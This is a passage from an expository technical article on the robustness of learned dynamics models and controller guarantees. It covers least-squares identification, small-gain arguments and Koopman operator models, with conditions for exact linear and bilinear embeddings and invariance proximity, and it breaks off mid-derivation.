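# Robustness of learned dynamics models when their assumptions fail: approximate invariance, wrong noise models and tampered data

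## What is a learned dynamics model, and what does a controller guarantee promise?

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to some rule, such as a drone in flight, a chemical reactor or a power grid. Control theory describes such a system by its state, a list of numbers that captures everything about the present that matters for the future. A drone's state consists of its position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation. An input is a quantity an engineer or computer can choose, such as the speed of a rotor, while a disturbance is an influence nobody chooses, such as a gust of wind. The dynamics are a function that maps the present state x, the input u and the disturbance w to the next state x⁺.

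Engineers often derive that function from physics. A learned dynamics model is instead fitted to records of states, inputs and the states that followed. A statistical procedure searches a family of candidate functions for the one that best predicts the next state. The family may consist of linear functions, neural networks, Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions) or Koopman models, which are linear in chosen functions of the state.

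A controller is a rule for choosing a system's input. A feedback controller uses the measured state to choose it, and the system and controller running together form a closed loop. The simplest requirement for a closed loop is stability, which means that a system that starts away from its target state returns to it if there are no disturbances, and stays within some limited distance of it if disturbances never stop. In an unstable loop, small deviations grow. With feedback, a wrong prediction from the model leads to a wrong input, which alters the next state, which the controller then measures and acts on. As this cycle repeats, the effect of the same model error can die out or build up.

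### From data to controller

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, set out the usual pipeline for a linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w with unknown matrices A and B. They run short experiments from rest with random inputs and estimate A and B by least squares. They then bound the error of each estimate, either with a theorem or with a bootstrap, which refits the model to many simulated data sets and measures the spread of the estimates. Finally, they search for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over all systems within those bounds. Any controller this search finds stabilises every system within the bounds, so it stabilises the real system if that system is among them.

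Certainty equivalence is a shortcut that skips the error bound and designs the controller as if the estimates were exact. Dean and colleagues compared it with robust design on a slightly unstable system with three state variables, repeating the whole identification 100 times. After 60 six-step experiments, the shortcut gave a stabilising controller in roughly 80 of the 100 repetitions. In the others the user got no warning, whereas a user of robust design finds out when the error bounds are too wide, because the design problem then has no solution. Where the shortcut stabilised the system, however, it often outperformed the robust controllers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding theory. For a model error of size ε, the proven bound on excess cost shrinks like ε² under certainty equivalence, once ε is small enough for stability,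 but only like ε under robust design. At the time of the survey, nobody knew whether this gap was real or a product of the proofs.

### The scalar example

Most of what can go wrong already shows up in a system with one state variable:

x⁺ = ax + u + w

Here a is a fixed but unknown number. If a = 1.2 and nobody intervenes, deviations grow by 20 percent a step. An engineer estimates a from data, calls the estimate â, and applies the input u = −âx, which cancels the predicted motion. Substituting gives the closed loop

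x⁺ = (a − â)x + w

Without disturbances, each step multiplies the state by a − â, so the loop is stable exactly when |a − â| < 1. Even a poor estimate can meet this condition. With a = 1.2 and an estimate of 0.5, the loop still shrinks deviations by 30 percent a step. A better estimate improves performance. If the disturbances are independent with variance σ², the variance of the state settles at σ²/(1 − (a − â)²), which is 1.33σ² for an estimation error of 0.5 and 5.3σ² for an error of 0.9.

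Such direct calculation is seldom possible for larger systems, so stability proofs mostly use a Lyapunov function. This is an energy-like function V of the state, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step of the closed loop reduces V by at least a fixed proportion, V goes to zero and the state goes to the target. The method needs only a one-step inequality, not a solution of the dynamics. In the scalar example, V(x) = x² works. Without disturbances, its next value is (a − â)²x², which is smaller than x² exactly when |a − â| < 1. With disturbances, V falls on average only while x² exceeds σ²/(1 − (a − â)²), so the state ends up in a band around the target. A Lyapunov function also shows how much model error a design can tolerate. If V falls by some margin under the model, and the model error can never raise V by as much as that margin, then V also falls on the real system.

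The small-gain theorem, which Zames published in 1966, gives another way to prove stability. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, where a signal's size is the square root of its summed squares over time. The theorem treats the closed loop as two connected parts, the model with its controller and the model error, where the output of each is the input to the other. Each trip around the loop multiplies a signal's size by at most the product of the two gains. If that product is below one, the contributions from successive trips shrink geometrically and their sum stays bounded. In the scalar example, the real system is the model plus an error signal d = (a − â)x, and the controller reduces the loop to x⁺ = d + w. The gain from d to x is one and the gain of the error is |a − â|, so the loop is stable if |a − â| < 1, the same condition as before.

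The small-gain argument holds even when the error is not a fixed multiple of the state. The signal d could come from a nonlinear or time-varying effect. If the total size of d is at most h times that of the state, with h < 1, and the system starts at zero, the total size of the state stays below that of the disturbance divided by 1 − h. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2021) describes unmodelled dynamics this way and defines a controller's robustness as the largest h it tolerates. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese) applies the small-gain theorem to a common engineering case, a model that is accurate for slow motions but less accurate for fast ones. The theorem's weakness is that it considers only the size of the error, so an error that pushes the state towards its target counts against the controller as much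 as one that pushes it away.

### How a confidence interval becomes a guarantee

Since a is unknown, nobody can check directly whether |a − â| < 1. What statistics can supply is an interval around â that contains a with high probability. Tsiamis and colleagues work this out for the scalar system without input, x⁺ = ax + w, assuming |a| < 1 and independent Gaussian disturbances of variance 1. From one record of T steps, the least-squares estimate lies within ε of a with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

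T ≥ c · (1 − a²)/ε² · log(1/δ)

and that T also exceeds a burn-in time proportional to log(1/δ), during which the data are too few for any useful bound. The number c is a constant that does not depend on the system. Because 1 − a² is never more than 1, an engineer can replace it with 1 and choose T without knowing a.

If the engineer picks ε = 0.5, the error is at most 0.5 with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the error is that small, the controller u = −âx at least halves every deviation at each step. The bound on the estimation error therefore gives a guarantee about the closed loop. By the formula, halving ε requires four times as much data, while cutting the failure probability δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 requires only twice as much.

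Such bounds are safe but loose. The theorem of Dean and colleagues also covers unstable systems, because each of their experiments restarts from zero. With a = 1, experiments of six steps, inputs as strong as the disturbances and δ = 0.05, their formula guarantees |a − â| < 1 only after about 420 experiments. By then the typical error is near 0.015, according to the ordinary large-sample formula. The theorem's bound on the error in A also depends on the true A and B, so a user cannot compute it. This is one reason to use the bootstrap, which in their simulations gave error estimates about twice the true errors.

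### The form of a guarantee and its three groups of assumptions

A controller guarantee states that, if certain assumptions hold, the closed loop has a given property with probability at least 1 − δ. The property may be stability, staying inside a safe region, or a limit on cost or on regret (the cost beyond that of the best controller for the true system). The probability refers to the data, because a fixed controller either stabilises the system or does not. If δ = 0.05, a laboratory repeating the whole procedure would get a bad controller at most one time in twenty. The guarantee must also cover every system in some class. Otherwise, a method that ignores the data and always returns â = 0.7 would have a perfect guarantee for the one system with a = 0.7.

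The assumptions fall into three groups, and the theorem of Dean and colleagues has examples of each. The first group is about model structure. The real system is linear, its matrices do not change over time, and the engineer measures the whole state. The second is about noise, which is Gaussian, with the same variance at every step and no dependence between steps. The third is about data integrity. The recorded states are the ones that occurred, and the recorded inputs are the ones the system received. This assumption is usually left unstated in such theorems, as it is here, but it matters just as much as the others. If someone alters the records of the scalar system by adding 1.1x to each successor state, the estimate shifts by 1.1 and the resulting loop is unstable (small estimation errors aside). The scatter around the fitted line does not change, so the fit looks as good as it did before.

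The noise term w also contains any structure that the chosen family of functions cannot express. The proofs that Tsiamis and colleagues survey can do without independent noise, but they still need noise that averages to zero at each step, whatever happened before. Tsiamis and colleagues consider this close to assuming realizability, which means that the true system is one of the candidates the engineer is choosing from. An unmodelled nonlinearity violates realizability because the supposed noise then depends on the state.

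### Errors that more data cannot remove

Suppose the true system is x⁺ = ax + 0.1x³ + u + w, but the engineer still fits a straight line, using states drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s². As the data grow, the fitted slope â converges to a + 0.3s². The gap between â and this limit is estimation error, which shrinks with more data. The remaining gap of 0.3s² between the limit and a is bias from fitting a straight line, and no amount of data reduces it. A standard confidence interval accounts only for the estimation error. With more data, it narrows around a + 0.3s² and eventually excludes the true a, even though its nominal confidence level is still 95 percent.

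Research on Koopman models calls this bias projection error, which comes from describing the system with a finite list of functions. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) separates it from estimation error, which comes from learning from finite data. For a list of M functions and independent samples, a known bound brings the estimation error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples proportional to M²/(δε²). The bound does not cover projection error. *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) explains that projection error disappears if the chosen space of functions is closed under the dynamics, a condition known as invariance.

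### Void guarantees and actual failures

The cubic example violates the assumption of linearity, so a guarantee that rests on that assumption gives no information about the real closed loop, whatever the value of s. The controller may still work. With s = 1 and plenty of data, and ignoring the disturbance, the closed loop is x⁺ = −0.3x + 0.1x³, and deviations die out if the state starts within about 3.6 of the target. An engineer who never saw a larger deviation would call the design a success. With s = 2, the data cover a wider range of states, which is normally an advantage, but the controller fails to stabilise the target. The loop becomes x⁺ = −1.2x + 0.1x³, so small deviations grow until the state jumps back and forth between about 1.4 and −1.4 indefinitely.

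The distinction matters in practice because controllers that work often have void or missing guarantees. Strässer and colleagues report that controllers built on linear Koopman models have tracked reference motions on a soft robot in real time, although such models generally cannot represent a nonlinear system with inputs. They warn that these controllers may fail, since they have no closed-loop guarantee. Even when every assumption holds, a controller with a guarantee can still fail in the fraction δ of cases that the guarantee does not cover.

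A robust design also doesn't reliably warn that its guarantee is void. The procedure of Dean and colleagues reports a problem when its error bounds are too wide for any controller to cover, but it guarantees stability only if those bounds exceed the true errors. In the cubic example, an interval from the standard formula narrows with every new data point, for both s = 1 and s = 2, so the design step finds a controller more easily as data accumulates, while the bias stays the same.

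## When can a nonlinear system be written exactly as a linear one?

Koopman models are designed to avoid the bias of the cubic example. They track the original state and functions of it, such as squares and products, chosen so that the combined variables evolve linearly even though the original state alone does not. If the combined variables evolve exactly linearly, an engineer can apply linear control theory to the nonlinear system without approximation.

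### The Koopman operator and its fit to data

Consider a system without inputs or disturbances, x⁺ = F(x). An observable is a function g that assigns a number to each state, such as a coordinate or its square. The Koopman operator K, which goes back to work by Bernard Koopman in the 1930s, takes g to its value one step later:

Kg = g∘F, which means (Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

For example, if x⁺ = 0.9x and g(x) = x², then Kg is the function 0.81x². The operator K is linear, since K(αg + βh) = αKg + βKh for any observables g and h and any numbers α and β. This holds however nonlinear F is, because K acts on functions rather than on states. But the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions.

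A computer can handle only finitely many observables, so the engineer picks a dictionary ψ₁, …, ψ_M and stacks their values into a vector Ψ(x), the lifted state. The space of weighted sums of the dictionary functions is invariant if K maps every function in it to a function in it. In that case, the next value of each ψᵢ is a weighted sum of the dictionary functions' present values. The weights form a matrix A, and Ψ(x⁺) = AΨ(x) holds exactly at every state. If the space also contains the coordinates of the state, there is a matrix C with x = CΨ(x), so the engineer can recover the predicted state by multiplying the predicted lifted state by C.

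Extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD) estimates A from pairs of states and successors. It puts the lifted states into the columns of a matrix Ψ_X and the lifted successors into the columns of Ψ_Y, then minimises the sum of squared entries of Ψ_Y − AΨ_X. The solution is

A = Ψ_Y Ψ_Xᵀ (Ψ_X Ψ_Xᵀ)⁻¹

as long as the rows of Ψ_X are linearly independent. With an invariant space and noise-free data, the fit leaves no residual and A is exact. Without invariance the formula still returns a matrix, but this matrix describes K followed by a projection back onto the chosen space.

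### One system that closes and one that does not

The following system has a single nonlinear term:

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁
x₂⁺ = 0.4x₂ + 0.4x₁²

Take the dictionary (x₁, x₂, x₁²). The next value of x₁² is (0.9x₁)² = 0.81x₁², a multiple of a function already on the list. With z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ and z₃ = x₁², the system becomes

z₁⁺ = 0.9z₁
z₂⁺ = 0.4z₂ + 0.4z₃
z₃⁺ = 0.81z₃

Three observed steps, such as those starting from (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), are enough for EDMD to find every coefficient. The matrix has eigenvalues 0.9, 0.81 and 0.4, all below one, so the nonlinear system converges to the origin from every starting state. Linearising at the origin would prove this only for nearby starting states.

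The lifted system also has trajectories that the real one lacks. Real states satisfy z₃ = z₁², so a lifted state that violates this equation corresponds to no real state. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (Shang, Haseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which an incorrectly lifted starting point leads to a trajectory that the nonlinear system can never follow.

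Now add a small term to the second equation:

x₂⁺ = 0.4x₂ + 0.4x₁² + 0.01x₂²

The next value of x₂ contains x₂², so x₂² has to join the dictionary. Its own next value is

0.16x₂² + 0.32x₁²x₂ + 0.16x₁⁴ + 0.008x₂³ + 0.008x₁²x₂² + 0.0001x₂⁴

which brings in five more functions. Adding those produces powers up to x₂⁸, then x₂¹⁶, and so on. A cleverer dictionary cannot help. Any invariant space that contains x₂ must also contain Kx₂, K²x₂ and all later iterates, which are polynomials of degree 2, 4, 8 and so on in x₂. Polynomials of different degrees are linearly independent, so the space has infinitely many dimensions. The size of the coefficient makes no difference to this argument, although it does affect how large the error of a finite model is.

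### Why exact models are rare but widely assumed

By the same reasoning, an exact finite model exists only if following each coordinate through all its iterates produces finitely many independent functions. For a polynomial system with one state variable and degree two or more, the degree multiplies at every step, so no such model exists. That includes the cubic system x⁺ = ax + 0.1x³, where adding x³ to the dictionary requires adding x⁹ too. The two-variable example has an exact model because x₁ evolves linearly on its own and x₂ never appears in a nonlinear term. Other exact cases also depend on the system's structure. *Exact Finite Koopman Embedding of Block-Oriented Polynomial Systems (2025)*, for instance, treats systems built from linear dynamic blocks and polynomial functions.

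Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the state itself to be in the space. The constant function is always invariant, but it is useless because it carries no information about the state. In the modified example, the span of 1, x₁ and x₁² is still invariant, but it carries no information about x₂. For some other systems, suitable functions determine the state only through a nonlinear formula. *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (Liu, Ozay and Sontag, 2023) cites such results for systems confined to the region from which trajectories approach one stable equilibrium. A nonlinear formula is less convenient for control, because a limit such as x₂ ≤ 1 is linear in the lifted state if x = CΨ(x) but generally nonlinear otherwise, and the linear model then loses its main computational advantage.

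Many control papers still assume an exact model. Strässer and colleagues cite various work that builds on invariant spaces, including controller designs. Shang and colleagues report that researchers developed Koopman versions of two standard linear methods, the linear quadratic regulator and model predictive control (which re-plans the inputs at every step). According to them, these versions were proved exponentially stable for systems with exact finite linear models. Engineers also use these methods when nobody knows whether an exact model exists. The original stability theorem does not apply if the dictionary is not invariant, although later work covers some cases with small errors.

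### The dispute over several equilibria

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in once it gets there. Many nonlinear systems, such as a switch with an on and an off position, have several isolated equilibria. A linear system has either one equilibrium or a line, plane or larger subspace of them. This difference led to the often repeated claim that no system with several isolated equilibria can have an exact finite linear description that represents different states differently.

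Liu and colleagues describe an early numerical example with two equilibria, in which the computed functions diverged at one of them. Williams and colleagues then advised fitting a separate model in the region of attraction of each equilibrium, and Brunton and colleagues later stated that a one-to-one description was impossible. The usual reasoning has a gap, because a linear system with a line of equilibria could still work if the lifted states form a surface that crosses the line only at isolated points.

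Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, built such surfaces. They start from a linear system in three dimensions,

ẋ = y, ẏ = x, ż = 0

where the dot denotes the rate of change in continuous time. Every horizontal plane is invariant, and the z-axis is a line of equilibria. They take the planes z = 0 and z = 1, cut one quadrant out of each, and join the remaining pieces smoothly with trajectories of the same system. The result is a curved copy of the plane that meets the z-axis at just two points. Its motion is therefore that of a smooth planar system with two isolated equilibria, and it is exactly linear in three variables. Stacking more planes gives any finite number of equilibria, or infinitely many. For any finite number they can also arrange for the state to be among the observables, which takes 20 dimensions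 in the two-equilibrium case. The construction covers smooth continuous-time systems with two or more state variables. It shows that some such systems exist, not that a given system is one of them.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues explains why so many other examples fail. It concerns limit sets, the sets of states that trajectories approach in the long run, such as equilibria and repeating cycles. Its assumptions are these:

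- The system runs in continuous time without inputs, and its solutions are unique and depend continuously on the starting state.
- The region of interest is path-connected, meaning that a continuous path within the region joins any two of its states, and trajectories never leave it.
- Every forward trajectory is precompact, which on the whole plane simply means bounded.
- There are at most countably many limit sets.

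Under these assumptions, any continuous map that turns the system into a finite-dimensional linear one sends all the limit sets to the same image. If the system has more than one limit set, the map cannot be one-to-one.

The system ẋ = x − x³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1, and every positive starting state leads to 1. Suppose a continuous Ψ turns its trajectories into those of a linear system ż = Az. The original trajectories are bounded, so the lifted ones are too, and the linear system can increase the distance between two of them by at most some fixed factor M. For a trajectory that starts at a small positive x₀, the lifted distance from the equilibrium at 0 starts at |Ψ(x₀) − Ψ(0)| and tends to |Ψ(1) − Ψ(0)|, so |Ψ(1) − Ψ(0)| is at most M|Ψ(x₀) − Ψ(0)|. Because Ψ is continuous, this bound goes to zero as x₀ approaches 0. Therefore Ψ(1) = Ψ(0), and the linear model cannot distinguish the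 two equilibria. The same argument applies to a system sampled at fixed intervals.

Each assumption is needed. If Ψ can be discontinuous, Liu and colleagues give a one-to-one linear description of a system with three equilibria. If there can be uncountably many limit sets, a linear system with a line of equilibria is a counterexample. Whether a linear description exists also depends on the region of states. For x < 1, the system ẋ = x² − 1 becomes ż = −2z under z = (x + 1)/(x − 1), but including x = 1, a second equilibrium, makes any continuous one-to-one linear description impossible.

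The counterexamples of Arathoon and Kvalheim do not contradict the theorem, because some of their trajectories run off to infinity. Arathoon and Kvalheim also list further obstacles, such as several stable equilibria or a trajectory that leads from one equilibrium to another. The counterexamples show that the general claim was wrong, but it holds for most systems an engineer would meet in this setting, where motions stay bounded. One such system is the Duffing oscillator with two stable positions, which Mezić and colleagues use to demonstrate EDMD. Their dictionary includes the state, which makes Ψ one-to-one, and no finite dictionary of continuous functions that includes the state can be exactly invariant on the whole plane. *Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (Kvalheim and Arathoon, 2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for systems whose state space is compact or whose trajectories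 all approach a compact attractor.

Learning the observables from data doesn't remove the obstacle. Liu and colleagues show that, for any continuous function that distinguishes two limit sets, an exact fit to all the data becomes impossible once the sampling interval is short enough and enough data cover the region. This applies to both polynomials and neural networks, but it rules out only exact fits, so a model with some error can still distinguish the equilibria.

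### What changes when there is an input

Controllers need models with inputs, and most Koopman controllers that rely on linear theory use the form z⁺ = Az + Bu. The chain rule shows why this form is usually wrong. Let ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where g is the direction in which the input pushes the state. An observable ψ then changes at the rate

∇ψ(x)·f(x) + [∇ψ(x)·g(x)] u

The factor in square brackets multiplies the input and generally depends on the state. For example, with ẋ = −x + u and ψ = x², the rate of change of ψ is −2x² + 2xu. The term 2xu means that a positive input pushes x² up when x is positive, more strongly for larger x, and pushes it down when x is negative, so a constant matrix B cannot represent the input's effect.

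The form is exact only if the bracket is constant for every function in the dictionary. When g is constant, each observable must vary linearly along the input direction. *Limitations of LTI Koopman Modeling for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Heeg and Worthmann, 2026) shows that any curvature in that direction introduces bias. So the nonlinear functions an engineer adds to capture the dynamics can cause an error in how the model treats the input.

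A bilinear model includes products of the input and the lifted state. With one input it has the form ż = A₀z + uA₁z, where the dictionary includes the constant function 1 so that the model can also represent terms in u alone. In the example above, 1, x and x² form an exact bilinear model. More generally, for every system of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the chain rule gives the rate of change of an observable as one linear operator applied to it plus u times another. The bilinear form therefore adds no bias of its own, and the remaining error comes from using a finite dictionary. Strässer and colleagues use bilinear models for this reason when they need finite-data error bounds for controller design.

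In discrete time even a bilinear model may not be enough. Put an input into the first equation of the exact example, so that x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + u. The next value of x₁² is now

0.81x₁² + 1.8x₁u + u²

with both a product and a square of the input. Haseli and Cortés (2023), in *Modeling Nonlinear Control Systems via Koopman Control Family*, give the general form. They fix the input at each constant value in turn, which yields one Koopman operator per value, and ask for a finite space that is invariant under all of them. Such a space exists exactly when Ψ(x⁺) = A(u)Ψ(x) for some matrix A(u) that may depend on the input in any way. Linear and bilinear models are special cases. The example fits this form with the dictionary (x₁, x₂, x₁², 1).

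If the input enters the second equation instead, so that x₂⁺ = 0.4x₂ + 0.4x₁² + u, the linear model stays exact.

### The 2026 conditions for linear models

Shang and colleagues turned this observation into a complete characterisation for discrete-time systems. If a system has an exact linear model, its state after any number of steps is affine in the inputs, meaning that it equals a term fixed by the starting state plus a fixed linear combination of the inputs. The system x⁺ = x² + u meets this condition after one step but not after two, because the second state contains u₀², the square of the first input. The example above also fails at the second step when the actuator is on x₁.

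Their main theorems assume that the set of states is open and convex, that the set of inputs is open, that every state in the set is the successor of some state and input, and that the original state is a linear function of the lifted one. Under these assumptions an exact linear model exists, even with infinitely many observables, if and only if a linear change of coordinates brings the system into the form

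v⁺ = Cv + g(w) + Du
w⁺ = h(w)

The part w evolves on its own, unaffected by the input. The part v responds linearly to the input, and all the nonlinearity comes from w. A finite-dimensional model exists if and only if the system has this structure and the w-part has a finite-dimensional invariant space that contains w and g(w). With the actuator on x₂, the example has v = x₂, w = x₁, g(w) = 0.4w² and h(w) = 0.9w.

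This severely restricts control, because inputs cannot affect any nonlinear part of such a system. Heeg and Worthmann reach an even more restrictive result in continuous time, and the case of one state variable illustrates the idea. Let ẋ = f(x) + u, and suppose x belongs to a function space on which the model is exactly linear. The rate of change of x is f(x) + u, so f must also belong to the space. The rate of change of f is f′(x)f(x) + f′(x)u, and a linear model requires the coefficient of u to be constant. So f′ is constant, which makes f a straight line and means the original system was already linear up to a constant.

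The result for n state variables assumes that the coordinates belong to the function space and that the system is "directionally excitable". This second condition holds if one can obtain n independent directions by starting with those in which the inputs push the state and repeatedly multiplying them by the derivative matrix of f, evaluated at freely chosen states. A controllable linearisation at a single state is sufficient. Under these assumptions, an exact linear Koopman model exists only if the system is already affine linear, and every observable in the model is an affine function of the state. This remains true with infinitely many observables. If the system is not directionally excitable, an uncontrolled part may still be nonlinear, much as in the discrete-time result.

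Larger dictionaries can't remove the error either. For systems without inputs, finite-horizon EDMD predictions converge to the true values under suitable conditions as the dictionary and the data grow. But Shang and colleagues show that when a system with inputs has no exact linear model, there is a limit to how closely linear Koopman models can approximate it. Shang and colleagues also provide a symbolic procedure that tests for the required structure, which engineers can use to check whether a better dictionary could help. However, the procedure requires the system's equations, which people who learn models from data often don't have.

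An inexact linear model may still be useful. *SLiDE (2026)*, a forecasting method, deliberately makes the effect of the input independent of the lifted state. If the resulting error is bounded at each step and the model's own dynamics are stable, the forecast error stays bounded however far ahead the forecast goes. This result applies to forecasts under a given input sequence and does not guarantee stability when a controller chooses the inputs.

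### The 2026 conditions for bilinear models

Bilinear models avoid the structural bias, but exact finite-dimensional ones are also rare. In *On Lie-Algebraic Conditions for Finite-Dimensional Koopman Bilinear Embeddings of Control-Affine Systems*, Katayama and Susuki (2026) study smooth continuous-time systems in which the input enters linearly, ẋ = X₀(x) + u₁X₁(x) + … + u_mX_m(x). They require the lifted state to determine the original state, though not necessarily through a linear formula.

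The test uses the Lie bracket, which combines two vector fields X and Y into a third, DY·X − DX·Y, where D denotes the matrix of derivatives. The bracket describes the net drift from following the two fields alternately, forwards and then backwards. In an exact bilinear model with N observables, each vector field corresponds to an N×N matrix, and the bracket of two fields corresponds to AB − BA, where A and B are their matrices. At most N² such matrices can be linearly independent. So if repeated brackets of X₀, …, X_m keep producing new independent fields, no exact finite bilinear model exists. An engineer who knows the equations can check this without proposing any observables.

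Passing the test does not guarantee that a system has an exact linear model. Katayama and Susuki prove a sufficient condition, whose simplest case requires all the brackets to be zero and one of the vector fields to have a suitable finite linear model on its own. The general version requires a set of fields in which long enough chains of brackets are zero, and the bracket of any field in the set with any of the system's other fields must also be in the set. Many systems pass the test but do not meet the sufficient condition, and whether they have an exact linear model is an open question.

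Their example shows how demanding the necessary condition is. Take a body with position x and velocity y, pushed by a force u:

ẋ = y, ẏ = f(x, y) + u

where f is a polynomial of degree at most two. The brackets stop producing new fields only if f has the form ay² + by + c or ax + by + c. Any term in x² or xy rules out an exact model, so a spring whose force contains a quadratic term in its extension already fails. At least three of the six coefficients of f must be exactly zero, which means that a quadratic chosen at random fails with probability one. The calculation covers only this family of systems, but Katayama and Susuki draw a practical lesson from it for learned models in general. They recommend writing a learned bilinear model with an explicit residual, ż = A₀z + uA₁z + r(z, u) for a single input, and assessing r even when the dictionary is large.

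## How is a failure of invariance measured, and what does it do to predictions?

Most dictionaries span a space that is not invariant, so an engineer needs to know how far a given space is from being invariant. Invariance proximity measures this as a one-step error. An error of 1 percent may be harmless, while an error of 80 percent makes the model useless for at least some functions.

### Invariance proximity as an angle

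Let V be the space that the dictionary spans, and let ‖g‖ be the root-mean-square value of an observable g over some distribution of states. The orthogonal projection P takes any function to the closest function in V. For a function g in V, the true next value Kg may lie outside V. The best approximation within V is then PKg, which is also what EDMD returns when the data are unlimited. The invariance proximity of V is the worst relative error of this approximation:

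I(V) = sup ‖Kg − PKg‖ / ‖Kg‖

The supremum runs over all g in V with ‖Kg‖ ≠ 0. It is 0 if V is invariant and 1 if, for some such g, Kg is orthogonal to every function in V.

The formula has a geometric meaning. Picture V as a plane and Kg as an arrow that sticks out of it. The projection drops a perpendicular from the tip of the arrow to the plane, so the length of the error divided by the length of the arrow is the sine of the angle between them. The worst case is therefore the largest angle between V and any arrow in the image space KV, which contains the next values of all functions in V. Principal angles make this precise. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in V and a direction in KV. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used. If θ_max is the last and largest of them, then

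I(V) = sin θ_max

A search over infinitely many functions thus becomes a routine matrix calculation. *Koopman Subspace Pruning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces via Principal Vectors* (2026) gives the same identity for kernel models, whose dictionary functions measure similarity to recorded states. Haseli and Cortés extended the measure to systems with inputs by combining the operators for all constant inputs into one operator on functions of state and input.

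The invariance proximity depends on the distribution of states, as the cubic system x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1x³ shows. Let V contain only the multiples of x, so that the model is a straight line through the origin. If the states are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the invariance proximity is 0.16. With standard deviation 2 it is 0.38, because the cubic term matters more at larger states. The invariance proximity is therefore of little use for judging prediction error when a controller takes the system into regions the distribution hardly covers.

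### Three nested dictionaries

Mezić and colleagues illustrate the measure on a system close to the modified example of the previous section:

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁
x₂⁺ = 0.4(sin x₂ + x₁²) + 0.01x₂²

Both state variables lie between −1 and 1. Three dictionaries, each containing the one before, have these values of invariance proximity:

- 1, x₁, x₁²: 0
- 1, x₁, x₂, x₁²: 0.048
- 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂²: 0.823

In the second space, the hardest function to predict is essentially x₂ − 0.49x₁². Subtracting that multiple of x₁² cancels the x₁² term in the next value and leaves 0.4 sin x₂ + 0.01x₂². The best straight-line fit to this is off by 4.8 percent, mostly because the sine is curved.

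Adding x₂² to the dictionary makes the error much larger, because the next value of x₂² contains the product 0.32x₁² sin x₂, which the dictionary cannot express. The relative error is about 42 percent for x₂² itself and 82 percent for a combination of x₂² and the other functions that cancels most of the predictable part.

Mezić and colleagues conclude that the third model is unreliable and that a larger space isn't necessarily better. This holds for a user who wants to predict arbitrary functions in the space, but the score doesn't measure the error in forecasting the state. Enlarging the space can never worsen the best one-step prediction of a fixed function such as x₂, since the old approximation is still available. Here the prediction of x₂ improves slightly, because the third space can represent the term 0.01x₂². The harm begins at the second step, when the forecast of x₂ starts to depend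 on the poor forecast of x₂². A perfect score doesn't guarantee a useful model either, since the first space has one but leaves out x₂ altogether.

### Why the training loss misleads

Engineers who learn the dictionary as well as the matrix, often with a neural network, commonly train both by minimising EDMD's least-squares error. *Temporal Forward-Backward Consistency, Not Residual Error, Measures the Prediction Accuracy* (Haseli and Cortés, 2022) showed that this error can approach zero without any improvement in the space the dictionary spans.

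Their example is the linear system x⁺ = 0.5x with the space spanned by x and x³ − x². The space is not invariant, because the next value of x³ − x² is x³/8 − x²/4, in which the two powers no longer have the same ratio. For any nonzero number α, the two functions

x and x + α(x³ − x²)

span this same space. But when α is small, the second function is nearly a copy of x, which EDMD predicts perfectly. For states spread evenly over [−2, 2], the relative training error is about 0.15 percent at α = 0.01 and 21 percent at α = 100. The worst relative error over the space is about 27 percent in both cases. An optimiser that is free to change α can therefore lower the loss simply by making the two functions more alike.

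Haseli and Cortés propose the consistency index instead. It uses two EDMD fits, one from states to successors, with matrix A_f, and one from successors back to states, with matrix A_b. On an invariant space, the two matrices are inverses. The index is the largest eigenvalue of I − A_f A_b, where I is the identity matrix, and its square root equals the invariance proximity computed over the recorded states. The index doesn't depend on the basis, but it needs many more samples than functions. If the numbers are equal and both data matrices are invertible, the two fits are always exact inverses and the index is zero regardless of the dynamics.

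The training loss is still useful for short-term forecasts of a few fixed observables. Haseli and Cortés note that minimising the prediction error for those observables is then a reasonable way to choose the other functions. However, the resulting space may not be close to invariant.

### Larger polynomial dictionaries on the Duffing oscillator

Mezić and colleagues also compared dictionaries on their Duffing oscillator, using 25 training pairs on a grid. They tried polynomials of degree up to four, 100 random sines and cosines, and 100 radial basis functions (bumps centred on clusters of data). The polynomials had the lowest average one-step error, but their training loss was large and their long-term predictions were poor.

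Mezić and colleagues then used 225 training pairs and enlarged the dictionaries. The errors fell and then levelled off for the sines and cosines and for the radial basis functions. For the polynomials, the training loss kept growing with the degree, and eventually the one-step predictions got worse too. They attribute both effects to an increasing lack of invariance.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The cubic force does make high powers produce still higher ones. However, the training loss depends on the scale of the functions, and x₁⁸ reaches 256 on this grid, so adding high powers can raise the loss by itself. The drop in one-step accuracy can't come from projection alone, because a larger space never increases the projection error of the state. With so few samples, estimation error probably contributed. Computing the invariance proximity for each degree would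 separate these effects.

### How errors grow over several steps

Repeated prediction adds another error. If the dictionary contains x and x², the second lifted coordinate should always equal the square of the first. The true Koopman operator preserves this relation, but an EDMD model generally doesn't.

A system with one state variable shows the consequence:

x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.2x²

Take the dictionary (1, x, x²) and unlimited data spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The model predicts x exactly for one step, since its next value is in the space. The next value of x² contains x³ and x⁴, which EDMD has to approximate. Writing z₁ for the predicted state and z₂ for its predicted square, the fitted model is

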